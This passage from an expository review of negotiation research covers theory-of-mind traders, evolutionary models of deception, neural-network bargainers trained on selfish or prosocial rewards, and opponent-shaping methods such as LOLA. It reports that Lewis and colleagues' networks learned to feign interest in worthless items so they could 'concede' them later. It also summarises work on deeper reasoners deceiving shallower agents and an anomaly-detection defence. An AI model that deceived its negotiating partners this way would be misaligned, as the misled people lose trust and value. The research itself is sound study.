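This explanation holds only if the partner draws inferences from offers. The agents' goals must also be hidden, because otherwise an offer would reveal nothing new about them. Finally, finding the right trade must be worth much more than winning a spare chip, as it is in Colored Trails.

Traders that reason at a higher order also look further ahead. A zero-order trader considers only whether its partner will accept an offer. A first-order trader also considers the partner's next move, and a second-order trader looks one round beyond that. Some of the benefit may therefore come from planning ahead rather than from thinking about what the partner believes. A zero-order trader that could plan two rounds ahead would help to separate these effects, but the simulations did not include one.

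The claim that no trader could do better by changing its behaviour also applies only to the strategies tested. The researchers varied learning speed and the order of theory of mind, and found that second-order traders had no reason to move away from the speed that was best for the pair. They did not test whether a stubborn zero-order trader could enter a population of second-order traders and spread, which it would do if it earned more from them than they earned from each other.

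### Students against simulated traders

To see whether people reason this way too, de Weerd and colleagues asked 27 students at the University of Groningen to play 24 games each against simulated traders. Each student played eight games against each type of trader (zero-order, first-order and second-order), in an order that varied between students. The students imagined they were attorneys negotiating with different clients. They knew their partner was a computer but did not know that its depth of reasoning would change.

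The researchers changed the rules by removing the penalty for each round and limiting each game to six offers. The player who received the sixth offer had to accept it or withdraw. The researchers also selected the games in advance, using only those in which the student could reach the goal with the eight chips in play and simulations had predicted that traders of different orders would produce different outcomes.

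| Simulated partner | Difference between the student's score and the partner's |
|---|---|
| Zero-order | Student ahead by 60 points |
| First-order | Student behind by 50 points |
| Second-order | No significant difference |

Games against second-order partners ended closest to Pareto efficiency on average, and games against first-order partners ended furthest from it. This fits the simulations, where second-order traders shared the surplus fairly evenly with each other. The zero-order result fits less well. In the simulations, zero-order traders that adapted slowly took the larger share from deeper reasoners, but in the experiment zero-order partners earned less than the students. The limit of six offers may have made holding out less useful, or the students may have been less willing than a first-order trader to settle for a small share, but the experiment cannot show which explanation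 is right.

The researchers also used a third-order simulated trader to estimate which kind of reasoning the students' offers most resembled. The offers looked more like first- and second-order reasoning than zero-order reasoning. When the partner was a second-order trader, their resemblance to second-order reasoning rose significantly within eight games, even though nobody had told the students that their partner had changed. The measure depends on the researchers' model of each kind of reasoning, and a student might make a similar offer for some other reason.

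Students and their partners both scored about 15 more points on average when the computer made the first offer, except that students facing a second-order trader did better when they made the first offer themselves. This exception reflects the use of offers to send messages. Zero- and first-order traders open with an offer they hope the partner will accept, while second-order traders tend to open with a less generous offer, usually meant to change the partner's mind.

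The similar scores against second-order partners are encouraging, but the lack of a significant difference among 27 people does not show that the scores were equal. The researchers chose games in which depth of reasoning should matter, so the differences may be smaller in ordinary negotiations. The experiment also did not let students choose a learning speed, so it does not show whether the incentive to hold out disappears for people as it did for the simulated traders.

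### Competing for a partner whose goal is visible

Before allowing repeated offers, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij studied a one-round version of Colored Trails in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*. Two proposers each make an offer to the same responder, who takes whichever is better for her or refuses both. All players can see each other's chips and goals, and spare chips are worth nothing. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and a player who falls short loses 10 for each missing step.

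Deeper reasoning here helps a proposer outbid its rival. Suppose Bill expects his rival to offer Rose a trade that takes her five of the six steps to her goal. He could match that offer and gain 40 points if she accepted, but she would choose between the two at random, so his expected gain is 20. If he instead offered her the chips to finish her route, she would certainly accept and he would gain 30, so he makes the more generous offer. Bill earns 10 points less than he would if she accepted a matching offer, and Rose earns 60 more.

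A first-order proposer would not reason this way because it assumes that its rival ignores what the responder wants. Across 10,000 random games, first-order proposers always earned more than zero-order ones. Second-order proposers earned a little more than first-order ones when the rival had theory of mind. Against a zero-order rival, first-order proposers did best because they modeled it correctly. Third-order reasoning brought no consistent further gain.

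De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, returned to this game with a larger board and a small reward for spare chips. Proposers first played 1,000 practice games, and the researchers then recorded one more game. They repeated this 5,000 times. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same from game to game, the average gains were as follows:

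| | Two zero-order proposers | Two second-order proposers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of each proposer | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Gain of the responder | 21.4 | 28.1 |
| Total | 51.4 | 56.9 |

The total rose by about a tenth, and all of the increase went to the responder. The proposers' small decline could be chance, since each average has a standard error of roughly 0.35. First-order proposers outscored zero-order ones whatever the rival's order, so each proposer had a reason to reason more deeply, even though proposers gained nothing when both did. This looks like a dilemma for the proposers, but it leads to larger offers, which increase the total. Second-order proposers raised their offers only when they believed that their rival could reason about the responder's goal, not out of generosity.

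The 2022 study also compared this stable setting with less predictable ones. When every game had a new board, new chips and new goals, zero-order proposers gained nothing, while a first-order proposer facing a zero-order rival gained 22.0 points. De Weerd and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is most useful in unpredictable settings. Second- and third-order reasoning added smaller gains, and fourth-order reasoning added none. The responder benefited from proposers' reasoning only up to the second order, so third-order reasoning helped only the proposer who used it.

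But how badly zero-order proposers do depends on how they learn. In this study, they kept separate records for every combination of board, chips and goal. With five colours on 25 squares, there are about 300 quadrillion possible boards, so experience from one game was useless in the next, and these proposers asked for all the chips. The zero-order traders in the earlier two-player simulations also met a new board each time, but they grouped offers by the number of chips on each side, so their experience carried over from game to game and they could do well.

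These one-round games show that second-order reasoning can raise the total, but they do not test the explanation from the two-player simulations. Proposers had nothing to signal because all goals were visible, and nobody could hold out for a better offer because there was only one round. The gains came from two proposers competing for one partner, and there is no such competition when Bill and Rose can trade only with each other.

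### When time is scarce

The benefit of deeper reasoning also depends on how demanding thinking and talking are. In *The Evolution of Theory of Mind in a Simulated Population*, Berends (2024) put zero-, first- and second-order traders into a shared environment where each had to gather enough resources through trade to survive. A trader who failed was replaced by a copy of a random member of the population, occasionally with a mutation. Berends simulated selection directly, whereas de Weerd and colleagues inferred its effects from average scores.

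Second-order traders usually led at first but soon died out. In the vast majority of runs, only zero-order traders were left at the end, even though they gained less per trade than their partners in every pairing with a deeper reasoner. First-order traders made the best deals. But negotiations between two traders with theory of mind could last up to eight rounds longer than those with a zero-order trader, and often reached the time limit without an agreement.

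To survive, a trader needed a high gain per round, which a high gain per deal doesn't ensure. With invented numbers, a trader who gains 2 units in a negotiation of 12 rounds earns about 0.17 per round, while one who gains only 1.4 but finishes in 4 rounds earns 0.35, about twice as much. Extra rounds did little harm in Colored Trails, so second-order traders could use them to send messages. In Berends' environment, the extra rounds threatened their survival. The problem was worse because many pairs of traders had no mutually beneficial deal, and a trader in such a pair lost nothing by giving up early.

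In a second experiment, traders remembered their previous partners and could avoid those with whom trade was hopeless. This shortened negotiations. First- and second-order traders survived somewhat more often, but zero-order traders still usually won.

Some of the delay came from the program. Berends found that first- and second-order traders kept repeating offers, probably because they started with full confidence in their deepest predictions and so ignored what they had learned from refusals. With less initial confidence, they might have survived longer. Traders could also see each other's stocks, and each always had a full stock of the resource it produced, which made it hard for second-order traders to mislead anyone. The thesis shows that an advantage in individual deals can disappear when a population has to live on the proceeds, but because of these design choices, it does not show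 that deep reasoners are bound to die out in general.

In other evolutionary models, which depth of reasoning survives depends on the game and on who else is playing it. De Weerd and colleagues describe a study by Marie Devaine, Guillaume Hollard and Jean Daunizeau in which only the deepest reasoners survived in a game of hide-and-seek. In a cooperative game where two players want to meet but prefer different places, the population settled at two-thirds second-order and one-third first-order players. They also cite work by Michael Franke and Paolo Galeazzi in which the simplest players could sometimes invade a population made up only of deep reasoners.

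### Deeper reasoning as a tool for deception

Bill could fall for the trick with the black chip because he took Rose's offer at face value. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) study this weakness in general in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. They argue that an agent logically cannot correctly model a partner who reasons more deeply than it does, because it would have to represent someone who already has a complete model of the agent. The partner can then choose actions that lead the agent to whatever false conclusion is most useful to the partner.

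One test case is a repeated ultimatum game, in which a sender makes offers and a receiver accepts or refuses them. A receiver that tries to infer what kind of sender it faces is vulnerable to a sender that knows this. For example, the sender could make stingy offers until the receiver concludes that it will never see a better one. Accepting a small share then looks like the receiver's best choice, although the sender would have given more.

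Alon and colleagues give the receiver a defence that doesn't require it to reason more deeply. The receiver compares the sender's behaviour with what it would expect from the kinds of sender it can imagine. If the two don't match, it stops relying on its own model and switches to a defensive policy, such as quitting the game even when staying would bring a higher payoff in the short run. This can make deception less profitable even if the receiver doesn't understand it. In both games tested, the ultimatum game and a zero-sum game, the defence led to less exploitation and more equal outcomes. A deceiver that knows about the defence can try to work around it, but has less freedom to act.

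In bargaining, such a defence can itself waste surplus. The threat to leave wastes nothing if it keeps the sender honest, but if the receiver mistakes an honest partner for a deceiver and walks away, both lose the whole deal. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of alarm can become so sensitive that it goes off when there is no deception. Bac's negotiators reached an impasse for a similar reason.

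Results from Colored Trails also qualify the claim that shallow reasoners are defenseless against deeper ones. Zero-order traders could take most of the surplus from second-order partners, although they could not model them. Misleading an agent about your goal works only if it tries to infer your goal. First-order traders try to do this and zero-order traders don't, so having a little theory of mind can be worse in this respect than having none.

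If deception benefits the deceiver, we might expect deceivers to spread until nobody cooperates. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) examines this in a mathematical model where evolution shapes both agents' preferences and their sophistication. Greater sophistication directly reduces an agent's fitness, but gives it some chance of deceiving a simpler opponent. A successful deceiver sees what its opponent wants and can make it believe anything about the deceiver's intended move. When deception fails, or when two agents are equally sophisticated, each sees what the other wants and they play a Nash equilibrium.

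They prove that, for almost all games, a population can be stable only if every pair plays efficiently, which in their model means achieving the largest total payoff. Suppose agents of one type waste surplus when they meet each other. A mutant could cooperate with other mutants but behave exactly as the original type does towards everyone else. It would do at least as well as the original type in every encounter and better when it met another mutant, so it would spread.

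Whether an efficient outcome really is stable depends on the cost of deception. As long as each agent has some way to punish a defector, the condition is that

gain from defecting < cost of extra sophistication ÷ chance of deceiving the simplest opponent.

If there are several higher levels of sophistication, the right-hand side is the smallest such ratio. Suppose Bill and Rose separately decide whether to give their caps away, and defecting on a partner who gives gains 10 dollars. If the only higher level costs 4 dollars per encounter and deceives a simple opponent half the time, the ratio is 8, so mutual giving is unstable. If it deceives a simple opponent only a third of the time, the ratio is 12 and mutual giving is stable.

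When deception is too easy, the population has no stable state of the kind Heller and Mohlin study. Even mutual keeping is unstable, because it is inefficient. Evolution can give the cooperators in their model preferences for things other than their own payoff, whereas second-order traders remain entirely selfish. The proof also assumes that equally sophisticated agents see each other's preferences, which removes much of the private information that makes bargaining wasteful.

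### Whether to inform or to mislead

Second-order reasoning does not guarantee an honest offer or a larger share. Its effect on the total depends on how much a deal is worth compared with the extra gain from a trick. In the black-chip example, the honest trade raises Rose's score by 550 points and a successful trick raises it by 600. Ignoring any penalty for extra rounds, she should mislead Bill only if her chance of a deal stays at least about 92% as high as it would be with the honest offer. If the honest offer leads to a deal 90% of the time and the trick only 70%, the honest offer earns her 495 points on average and the trick earns 420.

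If the bonus for reaching the goal drops from 500 points to 50, the honest trade is worth 100 points to Rose and the trick is worth 150. Everything else stays the same, including how deeply Rose reasons, how easily Bill is fooled, and the chances of a deal. Honesty then earns her 90 points on average and the trick earns 105, so a selfish second-order Rose misleads Bill, and more than a fifth of the deals that honesty would have produced fall through.

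## Neural-network negotiators trained on their own reward

De Weerd and colleagues decided in advance how their traders would reason and how fast they would learn. Between 2017 and 2023, other researchers left most of this to neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and let a reward shape how the networks bargained. These networks were small, and large language models have since overtaken them, so the exact scores are mostly of historical interest. But the researchers varied the rewards, the rules and the training partners, so their results help explain why selfish learners lose surplus.

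### Practising on a partner that agrees too easily

In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two agents divided five to seven books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. Each agent saw only its own values, which added up to 10 points for the whole collection. Their interests always conflicted enough that they could not both score 10. When one agent declared a deal, each separately entered the agreed division, and both scored 0 if the entries didn't match. They could also give up after ten turns, for a score of 0 each.

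The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between people and trained a network to imitate them. The network wrote fluently but compromised too readily, so they trained one copy further by reinforcement learning, with its own score as the reward. They kept the copy it practised against fixed, because updating both copies made the messages drift away from human language.

After each practice dialogue, every word that the learning copy had written received

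credit = 0.95ᵏ × (score − average score),

where k is the number of words from there to the end. Positive credit made a word more likely in future and negative credit made it less likely. If the average score is 6 and the network scores 8, its last word gets a credit of 2 and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.2. The partner's score doesn't appear in the formula.

The researchers also tried planning. Before each turn, the network generated ten possible messages, simulated how the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the highest expected score.

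Against the fixed imitation network, both methods worked very well. A plain imitator scored 5.4 to its partner's 5.5, while a network with both reinforcement learning and planning scored 8.3 to 4.2. Agreement rose from 88% to 94%, and the total rose from 10.9 to 12.5. The results against people were quite different:

| Network | Agreement | Network's score | Person's score | Total | Total when they agreed |
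|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 13.9 |
| Planning | 72.1% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 14.5 |
| Both | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 15.1 |

The network with both methods outscored its human partners but earned no more than the plain imitator did. Its partners earned 1.6 points less than the imitator's, so the total fell by about a sixth. The share of deals that were Pareto-efficient rose from 66% to 82%, and the loss came from talks that ended without a deal. Lewis and colleagues found that the networks tended to keep rephrasing the same demand, and that people often took nothing rather than give in.

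The networks also learned to feign interest in items that were worth nothing to them so that they could "concede" them later. In one dialogue, a network that earned points only for the two hats first requested the books as well. It then gave up the books and got both hats, for 10 points, while the person got everything else, for 6. No other division of those items has a higher total, so this deception did not reduce the total surplus.

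### Offers that bind and messages that don't

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues did not use human language and let both networks learn at the same time. Two agents divided a random pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had a private value between 0 and 10 for one unit of each kind. They took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing, whereas under the proportional-claims rule every game ends in a division.

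A selfish agent's reward was its own points, and a prosocial agent's was the sum of both agents' points. In some games, the agents could see each other's proposals, which were binding because accepting one put it into effect. In others, they could see only messages of up to six arbitrary symbols, which committed the sender to nothing. The agents still made proposals in these games, but their partners had to accept or refuse them unseen.

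This table gives the total as a fraction of the largest possible total, using the figures in the Cao and colleagues conference version:

| What the agents could see | Two selfish agents | Two prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Messages only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Neither | 0.77 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.75 is only slightly better than the agents would get if one of them took the whole pool. On average, one unit is worth 5 points to either agent and about 6.8 to whichever values it more, so giving one agent everything yields around 73% of the maximum total. Splitting every kind of item evenly gives the same result. Agents only do better than this by getting items to whoever values them more.

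Selfish agents that could see each other's proposals earned about equally, and each got more than half of what the entire pool was worth to it. When proposals are visible, a selfish agent has a reason to hold back, because its partner can refuse a greedy proposal and the game may end before another is made. If the agent has to give something up, it loses least by giving up what it values least. Its partner may well value that more, so a selfish concession can increase the total surplus.

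In one game, both agents valued a pepper at 8. A cherry was worth 7 to the first agent and 3 to the second, and the single strawberry was worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. After four proposals, the second agent was asking for four of the five peppers and one of the five cherries. That split would give the first agent 37 points and the second 35, a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

When proposals are hidden, a selfish agent should claim everything, because its partner cannot see the claim and so is no more likely to refuse a larger one. The selfish agents did this on each turn, whatever messages they exchanged. An agent that will claim everything regardless has no use for information about its partner's preferences, and the partner gains nothing by providing it.

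The agents trained on their own reward sent messages that consisted mostly of one repeated symbol. The researchers trained another network to predict the agents' private values from these messages. It was right 21% of the time for the first agent and 25% for the second, compared with 20% without any messages. For prosocial pairs, it was right 81% of the time about the second agent, which had learned to report its values while the first agent worked out the division.

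Free messages also didn't help selfish agents when proposals were visible, although an agent could then have used them to say which fruit it preferred. Cao and colleagues connect this to Crawford and Sobel's older game theory result that free messages lose their value when the sender's and receiver's interests are too far apart. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) mentions a similar negative result for selfish agents in the kind of dilemma that Leibo and colleagues studied.

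### A predictable last offer

The researchers made the number of turns in these games random, between 4 and 10, because selfish agents learned to play an ultimatum game when every game had exactly ten turns. The first agent made the proposal on turn nine, and the second could then only accept it or get nothing. The selfish agents used 9.99 turns on average, and their total fell from 0.87 to 0.76, close to what one agent gets by taking the whole pool. Prosocial agents with the same ten turns reached 0.96.

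The agents lost surplus because the one with the last offer claimed fruit that its partner valued more. Such a division can still be Pareto-efficient, as in Nash's example of barter without money. Waiting did not itself reduce the surplus, since the fruit kept its value until the deadline.

### Prosocial rewards

The prosocial agents did well even when they could see neither proposals nor messages. A simple rule explains most of this. If one agent claims the kinds of fruit it values at more than 5 and leaves the rest to its partner, the total is about 93% of the maximum, by the same arithmetic as before. Selfish agents that could see each other's proposals reached only 87%.

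But a selfish agent can easily exploit a prosocial one, because an agent rewarded for the sum of both scores does better by accepting a lopsided deal than by letting the talks fail. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one selfish agent with a community of ten others, some selfish and some prosocial. Against a single prosocial member, a selfish agent that moved first and used proposals got 81% of what the pool was worth to it. When it could also tell the members apart, it got 96%.

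In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) used a milder prosocial reward. Their agents negotiated which of six clauses to include in a contract. For each agent, the good clauses were worth 12 points in total and the bad ones −12. The agents exchanged complete drafts until one accepted the other's latest draft by repeating it, or until they reached 30 drafts without agreement. A selfish agent's reward was its own points. A prosocial agent also received its own points, but only if the deal was Pareto-efficient and left both sides with a positive score; otherwise it received −0.5, the same as for no deal.

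These are the average scores of agents that had trained together, as fractions of 12 points:

| Pair | Agreement | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prosocial | 96% | 0.65 and 0.66 | 1.31 |
| Selfish and prosocial | 92% | 0.73 and 0.55 | 1.28 |
| Two selfish | 88% | 0.54 and 0.69 | 1.23 |

The best possible deals would have produced a total of 1.40. Two prosocial agents came closest, but the selfish pair did nearly as well. If we count failed talks as zero, the selfish pair's completed deals were worth about 1.39 on average and the prosocial pair's about 1.36. The selfish pair's disadvantage therefore seems to come from reaching agreement less often, although they may have failed mostly in cases with less to gain.

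### One selfish agent gives in

The two selfish agents had the same reward function and shared one neural network, yet one ended up with a quarter more than the other. Sunder and colleagues explain that two stubborn agents can't reach a deal, so at least one has to compromise. One player yielding is also the expected outcome in a game of chicken. The only lasting difference between the agents was a label identifying which of the two the network was playing, and this was apparently enough to determine which one yielded.

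This arrangement works only between agents that learned it together. The researchers matched the winner of a selfish pair with a selfish agent that had trained with a prosocial partner. Both were used to partners that gave in. They agreed in only 59% of their games, and their total fell to 0.90.

Thirty-eight of the researchers' colleagues also played against the agents. Selfish agents reached a deal in 72–74% of their games and prosocial ones in 87–93%. All the agents earned about the same, between 0.57 and 0.61, but people earned around 0.4 against selfish agents and 0.6 against prosocial ones. The test may exaggerate the losses because people received a reward for each game in which they outscored the agent. That gave them a reason to refuse a deal that was good for them but better for the agent.

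An agent can also learn to refuse bad offers. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020), two selfish networks divided three goods that lost 5% of their value each round. At first the responding network accepted almost anything. Later in training it began to let some negotiations fail. Both scores fell sharply for a while, but this loss led the proposing network to offer more, and the division became more even. Chang calls the refusals a non-credible threat, which Rubinstein's equilibrium rules out. In a simpler game, where the total value grew by 30% each round, the networks learned to wait until nearly the last of 20 rounds. Selfish learners can therefore protect a surplus when both clearly gain by it. Chang notes that the work covers only one ordering of the agents' preferences.

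### A tougher training partner

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) returned to the task of dividing books, hats and balls to find out why selfish agents failed to reach deals with people. About 80% of the human dialogues end in a deal, so a network that imitates them tends to agree to almost anything. In one practice dialogue, it accepted a division that gave it 0 points and its partner 8. An agent that practises on such a partner never learns that refusing to compromise can leave it without a deal.

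When two of these selfish agents negotiated with each other, they failed to agree. In one example they had a book, two hats and two balls to divide. A hat was worth 3 to the first agent and 1 to the second, a ball was worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and the book was worth 2 to both. If the first agent took the hats and the second took the balls, each would have 6 points, and whoever got the book would have 8. Instead, both kept insisting on the book and at least one other item until the program stopped them, so both got 0 and they lost a surplus of 14.

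Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to change the reward to

own score − 0.75 × difference between the scores,

which discourages an agent from getting much more or much less than its partner. The other was to keep the selfish reward but change the training partner. They trained a new selfish agent against a fixed copy of the stubborn one, and ended any dialogue that reached 20 messages with 0 points for both. They then tested six agents in about 100 conversations each with people:

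| Reward | Training partner | No deal | Agent's score | Person's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation network | 20% | 5.6 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 24% | 5.2 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 10% | 5.9 | 6.2 | 12.1 |
| Fair | Imitation network | 5% | 6.0 | 5.7 | 11.7 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6% | 6.0 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5% | 5.8 | 5.6 | 11.4 |

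Practising with a selfish partner halved the selfish agent's failure rate and increased the total by nearly a fifth. The gain came mainly from the people's scores, since the differences between the agents' own scores were not statistically significant. This agent also had the highest total among talks that ended in a deal, 13.4, so it had learned to find better trades as well. Its lead over the fair agents is too small to be reliable with about 100 conversations each, but its selfish reward did not stop it from matching them.

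Practising with a fair partner didn't help a selfish agent. That training had the same 20-message limit, so the limit alone doesn't explain the improvement. To improve, the agent apparently had to practise with partners that wouldn't give in.

### When selfish reward was enough

Two selfish agents got 87% of the largest possible total in the fruit game and 88% in the contract game. In both games, each agent could see exactly what it was accepting and could refuse it. The agents in the fruit game didn't know which turn would be the last, and those in the contract game had practiced with each other for a long time. Their share fell to about 75% in the fruit game when proposals were hidden or the deadline was known, and to 64% in the contract game when a selfish agent met a selfish stranger.

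A selfish agent that has to deal with strangers therefore needs to train against partners that resist its demands. Lewis and colleagues' network learned to be greedy against a partner that resisted very little, so its high training scores were a poor guide to how it would do against people.

### Bad incentives or bad training

These failures might come from the networks' limited ability to learn or use language rather than from selfishness. In a training failure, an agent could raise its own reward by acting differently but hasn't learned to. In an incentive failure, each agent is already doing the best it can for itself given what the other does, and surplus is still lost. More training won't help with an incentive failure, but different rewards or rules might.

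Language caused some trouble, but the selfish agents that divided fruit or negotiated contracts used no English and still lost surplus. In nearly 30% of Chawla and colleagues' conversations, the person and the agent entered different final deals, mostly by mistake, and the researchers corrected these by hand. Lewis and colleagues counted mismatched entries as failures to agree, so some of their failed negotiations may have been misunderstandings. Their network with reinforcement learning and planning also tended to start messages with "I agree" and then make a counter-offer.

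The clearest test of language skill is the fruit game with neither messages nor visible proposals. Selfish and prosocial agents had the same kind of network and equally little information about each other, but the selfish pair reached 0.77 and the prosocial pair 0.95. A weakness of this comparison is that two networks with the same goal may also learn more easily. Still, better training would not have made the selfish agents more generous, because claiming everything is a selfish agent's best choice against any partner that can't see the claim. The same reasoning applies to the agent that knows it has the last offer.

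A better test for stubbornness is to hold one agent fixed and train the other against it to maximize its own reward. If the learner finds a better strategy than matching its partner's stubbornness, the original deadlock was a training failure. Chawla and colleagues' remedy was in effect this test, and the new agent learned to give in. As in the game of chicken, yielding is better than deadlock, because an agent that concedes the book scores 6 points instead of nothing. A purely selfish agent therefore already had a reason to compromise, but the standard training had failed to teach it to do so.

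Prosocial agents can fail in training too. In the fruit game they scored 0.99 with messages alone but 0.92 with both messages and proposals, although they could have ignored the proposals. Cao and colleagues suspect that the networks settled on using proposals early and never found the better method. In one contract negotiation, two prosocial agents included a clause that cost each of them a point.

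In the fruit game, two selfish agents that could see proposals fell 13 percentage points short of the maximum, but two prosocial agents in the same conditions also fell 7 points short. Around half of the selfish pair's loss may therefore have little to do with selfishness.

Chawla and colleagues' remedy also leaves open what happens when both negotiators keep learning. Their selfish agent learned to compromise with a fixed partner. They tried training an agent with partners that weren't fixed, but the training became unstable, as Lewis and colleagues had also found.

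## Learning to influence how the other agent learns

Most of the neural-network negotiators so far earned their reward from one negotiation at a time, so a greedy claim had no consequences after the talks ended. When the same two agents bargain repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did in earlier negotiations, so an agent can gain more by claiming less. But a threat to retaliate changes an agent's behaviour only if that agent learns from it, and the usual training methods don't account for the other agent's learning.

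### When repetition makes restraint worthwhile

In the proportional-claims game, T, R, P and S were 5.5, 5, 3 and 2.5, so claiming everything was dominant in a single round. Now suppose two agents play repeatedly with no known end, and a payoff one round later is worth d times as much, as in Rubinstein's model. The discount factor d can also reflect the chance of another round.

Let each agent cooperate until its partner claims everything once, and then claim everything forever. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 5 in every round. One that turns greedy earns 5.5 once and 3 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

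5/(1 − d) ≥ 5.5 + 3d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 5 ≥ 5.5 − 2.5d, so cooperation is an equilibrium exactly when d, the chance of meeting again, is at least 0.2.

The general threshold is (T − R) ÷ (T − P), which in this game equals l/h, the value of the lesser good divided by the value of the better one. With h = 5 and l = 0.1, a 2% chance of another round is enough. When l is close to h, the chance of another round has to be close to 100%, but mutual greed then wastes little.

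Under permanent retaliation, one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is a milder rule that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Its threshold here is also 0.2, because an agent that is greedy once and then goes back to cooperating gains 0.5 now and loses 2.5 in the next round.

The argument fails if both agents know which round is the last. Greed is dominant in that round, so neither agent can lose future cooperation by being greedy in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Repetition also doesn't remove the bad outcome, because if both agents claim everything in every round, neither gains by changing its own strategy. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) cites the folk theorem, which implies that an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many equilibria.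 Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on how they learn.

### Why naive learners still end up greedy

An agent's payoff in each round is 3, plus 2.5 if its partner cooperates, minus 0.5 if it cooperates itself. Cooperation therefore pays only if it makes the partner sufficiently more likely to cooperate in the next round:

d × 2.5 × (increase in the partner's chance of cooperating) > 0.5.

With d = 0.96, the increase has to be at least 21 percentage points. An untrained network responds more or less at random, so its claims hardly depend on what its partner just did. Greed is the better choice against such a network, and when two untrained networks train together, both learn to claim everything.

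Either agent could change this by starting to reward cooperation and punish greed. But a naive learner treats its partner as a fixed part of its surroundings, and it gains nothing by rewarding or punishing a fixed partner that ignores what it does. The benefit comes only later, when the partner has learned from the rewards and punishments.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners in 50 runs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gave each learner −1 per round and mutual greed gave −2. The learners ended up with −1.98 on average, although d was 0.96, easily high enough to sustain cooperation.

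Naive learners can even lose cooperation that they start with. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) used the same payoffs as Bill and Rose's decision to give or keep their caps. The agents played a single round, but they could still reciprocate because each could usually predict its partner's move and respond to the prediction. At first, they answered cooperation with cooperation and greed with greed, each about 95% of the time. Cooperation held for a few hundred learning steps and then decayed. Against a partner that almost always reciprocates, unconditional cooperation does slightly better than reciprocity because it avoids accidental retaliation. Each naive learner therefore drifted towards cooperating whatever its partner did, which took away the partner's reason to cooperate.

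### Predicting the partner's next step

Foerster and colleagues proposed a training method called LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", which started the line of work known as opponent shaping. LOLA changes a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in three steps:

1. The agent predicts how its partner will adjust its own parameters in the next learning step, on the assumption that the partner is a naive learner.
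2. It calculates its own reward as it would be after that adjustment.
3. It changes its parameters in the direction that raises this predicted reward, and counts the fact that its own behaviour affects how the partner adjusts.

For two agents with one parameter each, the direction of change is

direct effect on own reward + η × (effect of the partner's parameter on own reward) × (effect of own parameter on the partner's incentive),

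where η is the size of the learning step that the agent expects its partner to take. A naive learner uses only the direct effect.

Hutter's version of the ultimatum game shows what the extra term does in a bargain. A proposer with 10 dollars can offer a fair split of 5 each, or keep 8 and offer 2. The responder always accepts the fair split and accepts the unfair one with probability a. Let f be the probability of a fair offer, and suppose a and f are both one half. To simplify the arithmetic, assume the agents adjust these probabilities directly.

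The direct effect of a on the responder's reward is 2(1 − f), which is 1 when f = 1/2, so a naive responder learns to accept more unfair offers. The proposer's incentive to be fair is 5 − 8a, which falls by 8 for each unit of a. The responder gains 5 − 2a for each unit of f, which is 4 when a = 1/2. The extra term is therefore η × 4 × (−8), or −32η. If η is above 1/32, this term outweighs the direct effect, and the responder learns to refuse unfair offers more often. Each refusal costs it 2 dollars, but it predicts that the loss will teach the proposer to make fair offers more often. Hutter's LOLA responders behaved this way over part of the range of probabilities.

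In Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06 per round. The researchers also paired LOLA with naive learning. These are the agent's own average payoffs:

| | Partner is a naive learner | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is a naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **Agent uses LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA earns more than naive learning against either partner, and both agents do best when both use it. So in this game, a selfish designer would choose the method that is also best for the pair. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that modelled its partner as a LOLA learner. Against a LOLA agent, it earned −1.17, less than a second LOLA agent would have earned, and it also lowered its partner's payoff.

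LOLA needs to know its partner's parameters or estimate them from behaviour. Foerster and colleagues compared the two approaches in a game where an agent gains a point for picking up any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% when they used estimates. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

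### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues developed Advantage Alignment to influence a partner without simulating its learning steps. They assume that the partner is learning to increase its own reward, and that the more reward it expects to follow a move, the more often it chooses that move. If one of the partner's moves helped the agent, the agent can then encourage that move by making the rounds after it good for the partner.

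The calculation uses each agent's "advantage", which is how much more reward a round's moves bring the agent, counting later rounds, than it would expect on average in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage was positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that number with a modified advantage:

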